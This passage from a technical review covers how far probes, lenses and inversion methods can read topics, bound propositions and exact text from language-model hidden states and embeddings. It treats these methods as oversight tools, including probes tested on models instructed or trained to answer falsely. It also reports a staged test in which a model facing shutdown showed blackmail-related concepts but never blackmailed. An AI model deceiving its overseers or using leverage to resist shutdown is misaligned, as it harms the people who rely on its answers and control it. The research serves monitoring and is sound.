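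*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) reports a follow-up on 25 tasks. Mehrafarin and Konstas sorted each question's hidden states by whether patching them had produced the right answer, then subtracted half the average of the failed states from the average of the successful ones. Turning the direct prompt's last hidden state to point in the resulting direction raised Llama's accuracy from 46% to 85%, above the 69% it reached with written reasoning.

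However, sorting the states required the correct answers, so each direction may carry information about the answer that came from the labels rather than the model. When Mehrafarin and Konstas used the average of the failed states instead, accuracy fell to 9%. A single direction averaged over all the questions in a task left accuracy at 46%. Someone who knows the answer can evidently find a vector that pushes the model towards or away from it, but that doesn't mean the model had singled out the right answer.

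The clearest gap in Pythia closed within the first 2% of training, while Armstrong and colleagues found large gaps in finished models. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies used different tasks, and the gaps in finished models may come partly from how the researchers scored the models' own answers. Armstrong and colleagues fitted a direction to some questions and used it to choose answers to others, as an overseer who did not know the answers would have to. The patching study by Mehrafarin and colleagues instead tested whether any of thousands of patches would produce an answer the researchers already knew. An overseer without that answer could not tell which patch to trust.

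## Why topic is easy to read

Reading the topic of a text from hidden states takes much less effort than searching thousands of patches for an answer. A linear probe with a short list of labels usually does well. Many tokens carry evidence about the topic, so a method can pool it, and the probe has few options to choose from. Simple arithmetic establishes both of these effects. The topic also helps a model predict the next word, so training favors preserving it, and experiments on trained models support this explanation. Models may also learn broad distinctions before fine ones, but this is only a plausible explanation, because the evidence comes mostly from networks far simpler than a language model.

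### Repetition and dilution

Suppose a probe gives each token of a 100-token text a score that tends to be higher in medical texts than in legal ones. The scores also vary for reasons unrelated to topic, and the averages for the two kinds of text are only 0.3 standard deviations apart. With a threshold halfway between them, the score of a single token identifies the topic correctly

Φ(0.3 / 2) ≈ 56%

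of the time, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. Averaging all 100 scores leaves the difference between medical and legal texts unchanged. If the noise is independent from token to token, averaging also divides its standard deviation by √100 = 10. The separation grows to 3 standard deviations and the accuracy to Φ(1.5) ≈ 93%.

Now suppose that the probe detects a detail, such as a dose of 40 mg, which shifts the score by 3 standard deviations but only at one token. Reading that token alone gives 93% accuracy. Averaging over 100 tokens divides the shift by 100 but the noise by only 10, so the separation falls to 0.3 standard deviations and the accuracy to 56%.

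In real text the noise is not independent, since an unusual format or writing style can affect every token. If the noise at any two tokens has correlation ρ, the variance of an average over n tokens is

(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

times the variance at one token. For the 100-token text, this gives:

| Correlation between tokens | Accuracy on the topic | Accuracy on the detail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 56% |
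| 0.01 | 86% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 52% |

At a correlation of 0.1, accuracy on the topic would not exceed about 68%, even with an infinitely long text. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* reports a similar effect in the mouse visual cortex, where information about the direction of a moving image grows more slowly than the number of neurons because their noise is correlated. A probe on a language model may be able to avoid some of this loss. For example, if another direction in the hidden state encodes the writing style, the probe can subtract the style's effect.

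With real hidden states, averaging greatly improved Dingeto's gist probes. The cost to individual sentences is also measurable. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, consider k sentence vectors of equal length. They measure how far apart two vectors are by cosine distance, which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. If the average distance between sentences is C, their average distance from the pooled vector is

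1 − √(1 − C(k − 1)/k).

For ten sentences, this is about 0.05 if C is 0.1, and 0.2 if C is 0.4. The more the sentences differ, the less the pooled vector resembles any of them. A real embedding model does more than average sentence vectors, so Gao and colleagues tested whether this holds for one by embedding groups of ten sentences from scientific papers as single texts. The two distances rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

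Averaging dilutes the signal, and other ways of combining tokens dilute it less. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe that uses the highest-scoring token, so that a short harmful passage is not averaged away in a long text. In the example above, suppose the detail raises the score at one unknown token by 3 standard deviations. If the noise is independent across tokens, a threshold on the highest of the 100 scores would detect the detail with about 72% accuracy. This is better than averaging but worse than knowing which token to read, because some of the other 99 scores will be high by chance.

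### Topic as an aid to prediction

Knowing that a text is about medicine changes the probability of almost every possible next content word, whereas knowing a drug's dose matters at only a few positions. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) shows that a compressed representation of the past can omit information without harming next-token prediction only if that information doesn't affect the next token's probabilities. The representation can therefore omit the dose at most positions, but rarely the topic.

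Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, connect topic and prediction through a theorem about sequences whose order doesn't matter. For such sequences,

p(next word | words so far) = ∫ p(next word | θ) p(θ | words so far) dθ,

where θ is the mixture of topics behind the text. The best possible prediction is thus an average over topic mixtures, weighted by how probable each one is given the words so far. A model that predicts perfectly must behave as if it were inferring the topic. Word order does matter in real language, but the topic of a text depends little on it, so the researchers expected the result to hold approximately.

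To test this, they fitted Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA) with 20 topics to Wikipedia articles and to newsgroup posts. LDA is a standard topic model that treats a document as an unordered collection of words. They then trained linear probes to predict LDA's topic mixture for each document from a language model's hidden states. The table shows how often the probes and LDA agreed on the main topic.

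| Source of the hidden states | Wikipedia articles | Newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 86.7% | 61.4% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 87.3% | 62.6% |
| GPT-2 before training | 58.1% | 27.3% |
| Random guess | 5% | 5% |

Training clearly makes the topic easier to read, but Llama 2 does hardly better than GPT-2 despite having more than fifty times as many parameters. On the newsgroup posts, probes were also more accurate where the language model predicted the text better, even after controlling for position and for how predictable each document was. This is what one would expect if models track the topic because it helps with prediction, but it is only a correlation.

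Li, Li and Risteski (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, studied how a one-layer transformer learns topic structure when trained to fill in missing words. They proved that this structure appears in the word vectors if attention is fixed, and in the attention layer if the word vectors are fixed. In a training run that updated all the attention weights, attention stayed almost uniform for the first 400 steps, so each position received roughly an average over the document. Meanwhile, the matrix that determines what attention passes on grew quickly, and they proved that under uniform attention the best such matrix groups words by topic. A model may thus average over tokens itself and write the result to every position, which would explain why a single hidden state can reveal the topic. The proofs assume infinitely long documents and topics with no words in common, but the word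 vectors of BERT, which was trained on real text, also group words such as "frog" and "toad" by topic.

A more recent theory, from Cagnetta and Christensen's *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), describes how much text a model needs to identify a topic. Each document is generated from one of D topics, with its words drawn independently from that topic's distribution. As an ideal predictor that knows the topics reads more words, the probability it gives to wrong topics falls exponentially. The number of words it needs to identify the right topic therefore grows only with log D, so going from a thousand topics to a million doubles it.

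One-layer transformers trained on these documents closely matched the theory, but they did not always learn the topics. When there were many topics and limited training data, they learned a simpler rule, which gives each word the probability

(times it has appeared so far + 1) / (words read so far + vocabulary size).

This rule uses the words in the document but no information about which topics exist. The transformers began to use the actual topics only once the number of training tokens exceeded the number of topics times the vocabulary size. Training a model to predict text therefore encourages it to track the kinds of words in a text, but does not guarantee that it has a category such as medicine.

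### Learning broad distinctions first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analysed a network that learns which properties belong to which items, such as that a canary can fly. The network multiplies its input by two weight matrices in succession, with no nonlinear step, so they could solve its training exactly. A singular value decomposition splits the table of items and properties into separate distinctions, each with a singular value s that measures how much of the table it accounts for. If the network starts with small weights, it learns a distinction in time

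t ≈ (τ / s) ln(s / ε),

where τ depends on the learning rate and the number of examples, and ε is the distinction's small initial strength.

In a simple version of Saxe and colleagues' example, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose all grow, only the animals move, only the plants have roots, and each item has one unique property. The singular value of the distinction between animals and plants is √3 ≈ 1.73 times that of the distinction between canary and salmon. If we ignore the logarithm, the network learns the broader distinction in about 58% of the time it takes to learn the narrower one. Saxe and colleagues show that broader distinctions have larger singular values whenever the properties follow a family tree. A network with only one weight matrix learns all the distinctions at nearly the same time, so the order of learning depends on the network's depth as well as on the data.

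After training, the variance of this network's hidden states along each distinction is also proportional to s, so broad distinctions account for more of the differences between hidden states. This matters more for probing than the order of learning, since learning something early does not by itself make it easy to read afterwards.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, derive a similar relation for next-token prediction, with learning time proportional to 1/s. Their derivation replaces the usual training loss with squared error and treats the vector for each context as freely adjustable, whereas a transformer has to compute it. They also trained a two-layer transformer on sentences about organisms. It separated animals from plants by epoch 20 but learned finer classes, such as things that live in water, between epochs 40 and 200. *Humans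 and transformer LMs* (2026) found that in GPT-2, a model trained on ordinary text, classes of verbs become distinct early in training, before the model gradually learns about individual verbs.

The order in which a network learns distinctions also depends on the training algorithm. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified form of Muon, an algorithm that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model. A deep linear network trained with this simplified form learns all the distinctions at the same speed and finishes learning the weaker ones first. If this carries over to large transformers, models trained with Muon may not learn broad distinctions first. Comparing models trained with different algorithms would test whether learning order affects how easily probes can read topics and details.

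### Few options and many cues

A linear probe computes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold, which suits topics well. In Cagnetta and Christensen's setting, where words are independent once the topic is known, the log odds between two equally common topics are

log [P(medicine | text) / P(law | text)] = Σ (count of word w) × log [p(w | medicine) / p(w | law)],

summed over all words w. The best possible boundary between the topics is therefore linear in the word counts. If "nurse" is 10 times as likely in medical texts as in legal ones, and "mg" is 20 times as likely, a text that contains each word once has odds of 200 to 1 in favour of medicine. In reality, these words tend to occur together, so the odds overstate the evidence. But this overlap also makes the probe robust, because it can miss "mg" and still get the topic right. Swapping the nurse and the patient does not change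 the sum at all.

Topic is also easier to read when the probe has fewer topics to choose from. When Zhang, McCoy and colleagues fitted LDA with 100 topics instead of 20, the probe's accuracy on GPT-2 fell from 86.7% to 73.9% for the Wikipedia articles and from 61.4% to 42.3% for the newsgroup posts. The documents and the language model were the same, so the scores fell because the task was harder.

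Comparing how well probes recover topics and exact words can therefore exaggerate how much less a model stores about the words. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that generate text by filling in masked tokens over several steps. By the last step, linear probes recovered coarse semantic labels 62.3% of the time and the exact token 15.5% of the time. However, the token probe had to choose among 3,428 tokens on average. A third of the correct answers in the test had also never appeared in its training data, so it could not have scored much above 67% even if every hidden state had identified its token perfectly.

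### Would a word count do as well?

If topic depends mostly on vocabulary, a probe's success might show only that hidden states preserve the words. The test on Wikipedia articles and newsgroup posts cannot rule this out, because LDA computes its topics from word counts. Even with the untrained GPT-2, the probe agreed with LDA on 58% of the Wikipedia articles, because the probe itself can learn which words go with which topic. A probe on the untrained Pythia learned which numbers are large in much the same way.

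Zhang, McCoy and colleagues also compared language models with a method that ignores word order, using artificial documents generated from five topics. This method learned a vector for each word together with the probe. It identified the main topic in 85.8% of the documents, compared with 82.8% for a probe on a small transformer. When the documents mixed their topics more evenly, the figures were 79.4% and 70.5%. So a method based on individual words can do at least as well as a topic probe on hidden states.

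They then checked whether the transformer had learned anything about the topics or had merely given each word a different vector. They trained five transformers, each on documents from a different set of topics, and trained new probes to read each set of topics from each transformer. If the transformers had only given each word a different vector, the probes should have worked well on every set. They worked well only on the set used to train the transformer, so its vectors must have reflected how words go together in those topics. The contrast was weaker for a small version of BERT.

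Other evidence suggests that language models can recognise topics that a text does not name. In *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models*, Li, Abaskohi and colleagues (2026) asked language models for a one-word theme for each document, and used the resulting hidden states and next-word probabilities to train topic models. For a post about a player trade, the language models gave high probability to "hockey", a word that did not appear in the text. On three datasets, two of them of short texts, the resulting topics matched human labels better than those of every baseline, including several trained on word counts. However, the researchers prompted the language models for the theme, so the models may represent it less clearly when they read a text for another purpose.

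In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on stories with known topics, themes and styles. They used probes to read these labels rather than asking the models for a theme. In the larger models, the probes were about 30% less accurate near the first layers than in deeper ones. The first layers mostly encode individual words, so the later layers must have made the labels easier to read.

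A successful topic probe shows that a linear method can recover the topic from the hidden states. A comparison with an untrained network can show that training made this easier. To show that the model recognises the topic from more than vocabulary, researchers need texts whose vocabulary suggests a different topic, such as a business article full of medical metaphors. A probe that does no better than a word count adds little for someone who can already read the text. A probe could be more useful when the model is processing something the text never mentions, like the spiders in Gemma's hidden states.

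## Why a specific proposition is harder to read

A topic probe can add up evidence word by word, and the total is the same for "the nurse treated the patient" and "the patient treated the nurse." The order doesn't matter for identifying the topic, but it determines who treated whom. To read "Alice sued Bob" from hidden states, a method has to recover both people and the act, and also work out which of them sued. Researchers call this last step binding, which means connecting each participant to the right role or attribute. Even when a model binds everything correctly, the claim may be in a vector that the method doesn't read, or be hard to separate from everything else in the vector it does read.

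### Who sued whom

Suppose a single vector represented a sentence as the sum of its word vectors. Then

v(Alice) + v(sued) + v(Bob) = v(Bob) + v(sued) + v(Alice),

and no method could tell the two lawsuits apart, because their vectors are identical. Adding a vector for each person's role does not help:

[v(Alice) + plaintiff] + [v(Bob) + defendant] = [v(Bob) + plaintiff] + [v(Alice) + defendant].

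Multiplying the vectors for people and roles records who sued whom. A scheme that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 multiplies every number in a person's vector by every number in the vector for their role, which gives a table for each person, and then adds the tables. If Alice is (1, 0), Bob is (0, 1), plaintiff is (1, 0) and defendant is (0, 1), then "Alice sued Bob" becomes a table with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), while "Bob sued Alice" becomes one with the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying the first table by the plaintiff vector returns Alice's vector.

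Even these role-filler products can't identify who sued whom when there are two lawsuits. "Alice sued Bob, and Carol sued Dan" gives the same total as "Alice sued Dan, and Carol sued Bob", since each person has the same role in both. The representation also has to mark which lawsuit each person belongs to.

A transformer has a simpler option because it keeps a separate vector for each token. It can add one tag to the vectors at "Alice" and "Bob" and a different tag to those at "Carol" and "Dan". Addition is enough as long as the vectors stay separate. Averaging over positions, which helps so much with topics, adds the vectors together and loses the pairing.

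One could avoid the problem by training a probe to recognise each complete claim. But with 1,000 people and 500 verbs, there are 1,000 × 500 × 1,000 = 500 million claims of the form "Alice sued Bob", and each would need labelled examples. Probes for the people and the verbs need only 1,500 labels in total, but a further step then has to combine their outputs into a claim.

### Tags that bind

Language models do seem to use such tags. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta, short texts which said, for example, that Alice lives in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, and asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the hidden states at a name and at its country have the form

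name: f(Alice) + b(1), country: g(France) + b′(1),

where f and g encode the content and b and b′ encode a tag shared by the pair. Bob and Thailand get tag 2. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag matches his.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many texts, so that the names and countries cancelled out. They then swapped the tags on the two countries and left the countries in place. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now gave Alice's city as Bangkok and Bob's as Paris. Swapping the tags on the names had the same effect, and swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length changed almost nothing, so the model does use these specific directions.

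The tags also carry over to some other tasks. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags in texts with three name-country pairs. Tags from the same task gave 88% accuracy, tags from a task about fruits 80%, and tags from a task about coloured shapes 71%. Tags from short biographies gave only 47%, where chance is 33%. They also found a question-answering task in which the model binds differently. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), which also estimates tags from average differences, cautions that this approach may underestimate the mechanism if models encode binding nonlinearly or spread it over several subspaces.

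### Propositional probes

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used the tags to build a reading method in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. It is probably the clearest success so far at recovering whole claims from hidden states. They used Tulu-2-13B, a chat model based on Llama 2. Each text gave a country, an occupation and a favourite food for each of two people, so a correct reading consisted of six propositions, such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy). The training texts all followed a template: "Carol lives in Italy. Samuel lives in Japan. Carol likes to eat apples", and so on.

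The method begins with four linear probes, one each for names, countries, occupations and foods. Each probe takes the hidden state at every token and outputs either a value, such as "Italy", or nothing. The country probe's direction for Italy is the average hidden state for Italy minus the average for all countries.

The next step is to find the part of the hidden state that contains the tags. Feng and colleagues first moved both people's tags to their midpoint, which reduced the model to chance on who lived where. They then computed which pairs of directions made the correct answer more likely when a name's hidden state was shifted slightly along one and a country's along the other, which amounts to taking a second derivative. The 50 most important of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to swap the bindings in new texts, even texts with three people.

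Finally, the method compares the hidden states within those 50 dimensions and assigns each country, occupation and food to the name whose tag is most similar.

Feng and colleagues tested the probes on the templates, on short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same facts, and on Spanish translations of the stories. They compared the probes with asking the model directly. The table shows how often each method got all six propositions right, with the Jaccard index in brackets. This index is the number of propositions in both the answer and the truth, divided by the number in either.

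| Test | Propositional probes | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% (0.99) | 100% (1.00) |
| Stories | 55% (0.90) | 93% (0.98) |
| Spanish stories | 26% (0.78) | 40% (0.78) |
| Templates, after "Always answer the opposite" | 98% (0.99) | 7% (0.49) |
| Stories, after "Always answer the opposite" | 55% (0.90) | 4% (0.48) |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly | 9% (0.68) | 0% (0.00) |

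The Jaccard index needs a baseline for comparison. If a method recognises every name and attribute but assigns half of the attributes to the wrong person, its list and the correct list share three propositions out of nine in total, for a score of 0.33. When Feng and colleagues replaced the 50 dimensions with random ones, the probes also scored 0.33 on the templates and never got all six propositions right. The binding step therefore accounts for most of the 0.99 score.

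On the harder texts, though, more of the error came from finding the values than from binding them. In the stories, the probes found the right set of values 99% of the time for names, 85% for foods, 92% for countries and 88% for occupations. If their errors are independent, all four would be right for 68% of the stories, so perfect binding could have raised the method's accuracy from 55% to at most 68%. For the Spanish stories, the same calculation gives a limit of 35%, compared with 26% for the whole method.

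The results with misleading outputs are encouraging but narrower than they look. A model instructed to answer the opposite still has to represent the facts in order to reverse them, so they should remain readable. For the model trained to answer wrongly about Spanish texts, which is a harder case, the share of perfect readings fell from 26% to 9%. In a further test on gender stereotypes, the probes were less biased than the model's answers but still biased, apparently because the stereotypes had affected the binding itself.

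The method also avoids the hardest part of "Alice sued Bob", because it never reads the verb. It outputs LivesIn(Carol, Italy) because Italy is a country and LivesIn is the only relation in its list that takes a country. "Carol left Italy" would presumably produce the same output, and so would "Carol does not live in Italy", because the method cannot express negation. It also cannot handle two people in different roles, and Feng and colleagues leave role-filler binding to future work. With three people in the text, their similarity measure did not clearly separate the second from the third.

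*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) deals with the missing relations. In its example, one item was manufactured in Australia and another was designed in France. Both attributes are countries, so their type does not reveal the relation. The paper describes a grid-like arrangement in the hidden states, with a cell for each combination of entity and relation, and the attribute can be decoded from that cell. It also extends the study of binding to texts of several sentences.

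### Longer lists

Feng and Steinhardt studied texts with two or three pairs. Later work found that the tags largely encode order, so a model answers a question about the second person by looking up the second attribute. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models in *Mixing Mechanisms* and showed that this becomes unreliable in longer texts. They copied the last token's hidden state from one text into another, choosing the texts so that different ways of looking up an answer would produce different outputs. With 20 groups of entities, order determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list but explained only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups.

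Models make up for this with two other mechanisms. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model can answer "What does Ann love?" by finding the group that contains Ann. It cannot answer "Who loves pie?" the same way, because "Ann" comes before "pie", so the hidden state at "Ann" cannot contain "pie". Instead, the model retrieves a pointer to Ann and uses it to get her name. A simulation combining all three mechanisms matched the models' predictions with 95% agreement. A probe that relies only on order tags may therefore work well for two people but confuse neighbours in a list of twenty.

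Models can also recall only a limited number of pairs. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave open models lists of entities, each paired with a task, then asked for one entity's task. They recorded the list length at which recall had fallen more than halfway from its single-pair level to chance. Across 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters, this length ranged from 3 to 24, the longest list the test allowed. The median was 3 for models with older training recipes and 16 for newer ones. Increasing model size alone did not always raise this length, since the Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6 from 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

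### Facts stay where the text states them

Attention lets a model leave a fact at the token where it was stated and retrieve it only when needed. A vector from elsewhere in the text may therefore not contain the fact, in which case reading that vector alone can't recover it.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* shows how large this effect can be. Its texts describe objects in seven boxes, and each text ends with a query about one box. The probes read CodeLlama-13B's hidden state at the final token, just before the model names the contents. Probes for whether the text had mentioned an object were highly accurate, and probes for whether the queried box contained a given object reached almost 90% accuracy on the objects in the text, where chance is 50%. Probes for which box each object was in stayed below 30%, where chance is about 12%. That hidden state could therefore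 be used to list the objects in the text and the contents of the queried box, but not to locate the other objects reliably.

The text doesn't specify which box matters until the question. When the model processes the question, it gathers the relevant facts from earlier positions all at once. If the question had been about another box, the final vector would have contained different facts.

For a time, that vector may contain information about how to find the answer before it contains the answer. According to *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), earlier studies found that information about the order of entities appears first at their tokens in the middle layers, then moves to the final token, where the model uses it to retrieve the attribute. In Gemma 2 2B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues located this information at the last token in layers 16 to 18.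 Someone reading those layers might find something like "the second one" rather than a name.

Probing at the right position solves part of this problem, if one knows which position that is. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), an early attempt to read propositions from hidden states, used texts that began by listing the contents of several beakers in a fixed format. Its probe read a claim about the third beaker by averaging the hidden states of the eight tokens that had introduced that beaker. Ordinary text has no such fixed format, so an overseer wouldn't know in advance which tokens to probe.

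A token's hidden state can also hold facts about the previous entity, in a different form from facts about the current one. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters and probed the hidden states at the full stops. At each full stop, they could read the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's with high accuracy. The weights of the current-character and previous-character probes were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.11), so a probe trained to read "the current character is brave" would probably miss "the previous character was brave".

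The model uses what a character's tokens encode about the previous character only for some purposes. When Bogdan and Lindsey changed what Bob's tokens encoded about Alice, who came just before him, the model changed its answer about who came after Alice. It did not change its answers to questions such as whether anyone was tall or what the tall character was called, because it used Alice's own tokens for those. A probe on Bob's tokens could recover a true proposition about Alice that the model does not use to answer such questions about her.

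### Interference

Even at the right position, a hidden state encodes many features at once, and their directions overlap slightly. To see what this does to a reading method, suppose a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions is the sum of 100 active features, each a vector of length 1 in a random direction. The method scores a candidate feature by the dot product of its direction with the hidden state. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical overlap of 1/√4,096 ≈ 0.016. The overlaps with 100 active features add up like random noise, so an absent feature gets a score around 0 with a spread of

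√100 / √4,096 ≈ 0.16.

A feature that is present scores around 1, with nearly the same spread. If there is only one candidate, it is easy to tell whether it is present. If there are N absent candidates, the method also has to rule out the one with the highest score by chance, which is on average at most

0.16 × √(2 ln N).

This is about 0.34 for 10 candidates and 0.82 for a million (the exact averages are about 0.24 and 0.76). The true feature almost never loses to the best of 10 false ones, but it loses to the best of a million about 7% of the time. If it is only half as strong as the others, it loses about 8% of the time against 10 candidates and about 95% against a million.

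Topics resemble the first case because the list of candidates is short. Giving a separate direction to every pair of 1,000 plaintiffs and 1,000 defendants produces a million candidates. Searching for the plaintiff and the defendant separately reduces the bound for each search to about 0.58. This is another reason to read a claim in parts, but doing so requires the binding to be readable.

The example is probably too pessimistic about the vectors themselves. Training can make features that often occur together overlap less than random directions would, and a method can remove the effect of strong features before it looks for weaker ones. But tags can also interfere with each other. Feng and Steinhardt found that when they moved two tags close together, the model's accuracy dropped towards 50%, which is what guessing between two people would give.

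### Lists of concepts

Methods that break a hidden state into features handle much of the interference but usually return an unordered list. If a sparse autoencoder's active features are "Alice", "Bob" and "lawsuit", either person could be suing the other. A feature for "Alice as plaintiff" would show that Alice is suing, but only if the autoencoder had learned one. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, note more generally that sparse autoencoders, probes and methods based on the output matrix can only express weighted combinations of a fixed set of items.

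Such combinations preserve a good deal of content. Blasi Núñez and colleagues added and subtracted the hidden states of single words, as in king − man + woman, and gave the result to natural language autoencoders trained on ordinary hidden states. At the most informative position, 80–87% of the descriptions included the expected fourth word, and almost none mentioned the subtracted word.

The Jacobian lens, the Anthropic method that found "spiders" in Gemma's hidden states, returns a list of this kind. Its starting point is that a small change to the hidden state at one position and layer alters the final-layer hidden states there and at every later position. The Jacobian is the matrix that relates the two changes. To compute the lens for layer ℓ, the researchers averaged this matrix over positions and a thousand prompts:

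J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t.

They then multiply a hidden state by J(ℓ), rescale it and apply the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. As *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains, the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the model's general readiness to say a word with how it is using the concept in that context, and averaging isolates the general readiness. Whether Alice is suing or being sued is part of the context-specific use that averaging is meant to remove.

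In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a hidden state typically contained about 25 of the lens's word vectors at above-chance levels. Together, these vectors never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the hidden states, so the relations between concepts may well be in the rest. Each vector stands for a single token, and several can together represent one idea.

The lens is also better at categories than at particular items. At any comma in a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared near the top of the lens's output, even counting all the middle layers. When the list was 80 words from one category, nearly the whole category appeared after the model had read only the first few, including words it had not yet reached. After "shark" alone, the output included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". A word in the output may therefore reflect the general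 subject and not anything in the text.

In one staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Just before the model replied, the lens's output included "leverage", "threatening" and "solution". These words suggest blackmail, but a reader cannot tell from them who would threaten whom, or whether the model was considering a threat or recognising a temptation. In 180 runs, the unmodified model never attempted blackmail.

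*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) extends the lens to phrases. Adding or averaging token vectors would give "black hole" and "hole black" the same vector, so the paper's Concept Lens has the model process each phrase in order. It takes high-ranking tokens such as "black" as possible first words and has the model complete them, with the source text in its prompt. It then places each candidate phrase in an unrelated prompt, extracts a vector from the hidden states that follow, and compares that vector with the original hidden state.

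They tested it on 2,400 prompts that hint at a phrase without naming it, using five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The right phrase ranked in the top ten for 36.6% of prompts with the Jacobian lens and 54.5% with a related one, compared with 21.7% for an earlier method. When they added the right phrase to the candidates, it ranked in the top ten 80–99% of the time, so much of the difficulty was in proposing it. The same procedure could in principle compare "Alice sued Bob" with "Bob sued Alice", but these tests used concepts like "black hole", which are neither true nor false. Claims would also require proposing many more candidates.

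### Negation and swapped roles

Some models represent the equivalent of "not" without attaching it to the right claim. In the texts about boxes, the instruction "Remove the jar from Box 2" cancels an earlier statement about where the jar is. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* finds that models process this instruction by adding a tag that suppresses "jar" as an answer in general, instead of undoing the link between the jar and Box 2. The researchers used this finding to predict several kinds of mistakes, which the models then made. Cancelling the tag fixed some of these mistakes. A method that found "jar" and "removed" in the hidden states would still not show which box the jar had left.

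Bogdan and Lindsey tested whether models can track roles in sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Both people do both things, so the answer depends on who does what to which object. The model also has to connect two people to the single word "food". Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and several much larger models often failed too, although most were nearly perfect when each claim had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently, so the difficulty is not inherent to language models, but it is not known how these newer models solve the problem.

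The problem of the sum affects text embeddings most directly, because they represent a whole passage with a single vector. The crudest kind averages fixed word vectors. Suppose those word vectors all have the same length and are at right angles to each other. If two sentences are about equally long and neither repeats a word, their cosine similarity, which is 1 when their vectors point the same way, nearly equals their word overlap. Cosine similarity then has the same flaw as word overlap, because the nurse sentence is closer to its denial, and to the version with swapped roles, than to a paraphrase that makes the same claim.

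A trained embedding model can do better, because attention changes each word's vector before the model combines them. "Nurse" as the giver can have a different vector from "nurse" as the recipient. But training for search puts little pressure on the model to separate a sentence from its negated or role-swapped version, since someone looking for Mr Alvarez's medication record will want it whether or not he got his dose. Training examples that treat such pairs as mismatches would add that pressure.

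A sentence and its negation share a topic and nearly all their details, so it is reasonable for their embeddings to be very similar. A fairer test is whether a paraphrase is closer to the original than the negation is. Even an embedding that fails this test may encode the negation, because two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are still √(2 − 2 × 0.99) ≈ 0.14 apart. If negation shifts embeddings in a consistent direction, a probe could detect it, and a model trained to reconstruct the text might recover the "not".

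## Recovering exact text from embeddings and hidden states

Researchers have built models that reconstruct a text from its embedding. The best of them often reproduce passages of about 25 words exactly, including names, dates and punctuation. An exact copy preserves negation and who did what to whom, so these results are the strongest evidence against the idea that a vector holds only the gist. Most of them concern text embeddings, however, and researchers have so far recovered much less from the hidden states of ordinary language models.

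### Guessing, embedding and correcting

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced the best-known inversion method, vec2text. It assumes that someone has the embedding e of an unknown text and can run the embedding model φ on any text they like. They then look for

x̂ = argmax over x of cos(φ(x), e),

which is the text whose own embedding has the greatest cosine similarity to e. If the similarity reaches 1, they have almost certainly found the original, because different texts rarely share an embedding. Trying every text is impossible, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴⁴ sequences of 32 tokens. Vec2text therefore uses two trained models to narrow the search:

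1. One model turns e into a guess. It learned to do this from pairs of texts and embeddings, five million of them in the main experiment.
2. The embedding model embeds the guess, which gives a vector ê.
3. Another model, the corrector, takes in e, ê, the difference e − ê and the words of the guess, and writes a new guess.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat up to 50 times. The strongest version considers several candidates in each round and keeps those whose embeddings are closest to e.

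In one example, the text is a sentence from Wikipedia about a German artist called Nabo Gass. The name is correct from the start, and the other particulars follow:

| Guess | Similarity to target | Born | Birthplace | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | Artist |
| 2 | 0.99 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | Painter and glass artist |
| 3 | 0.99 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | Painter and glass artist |
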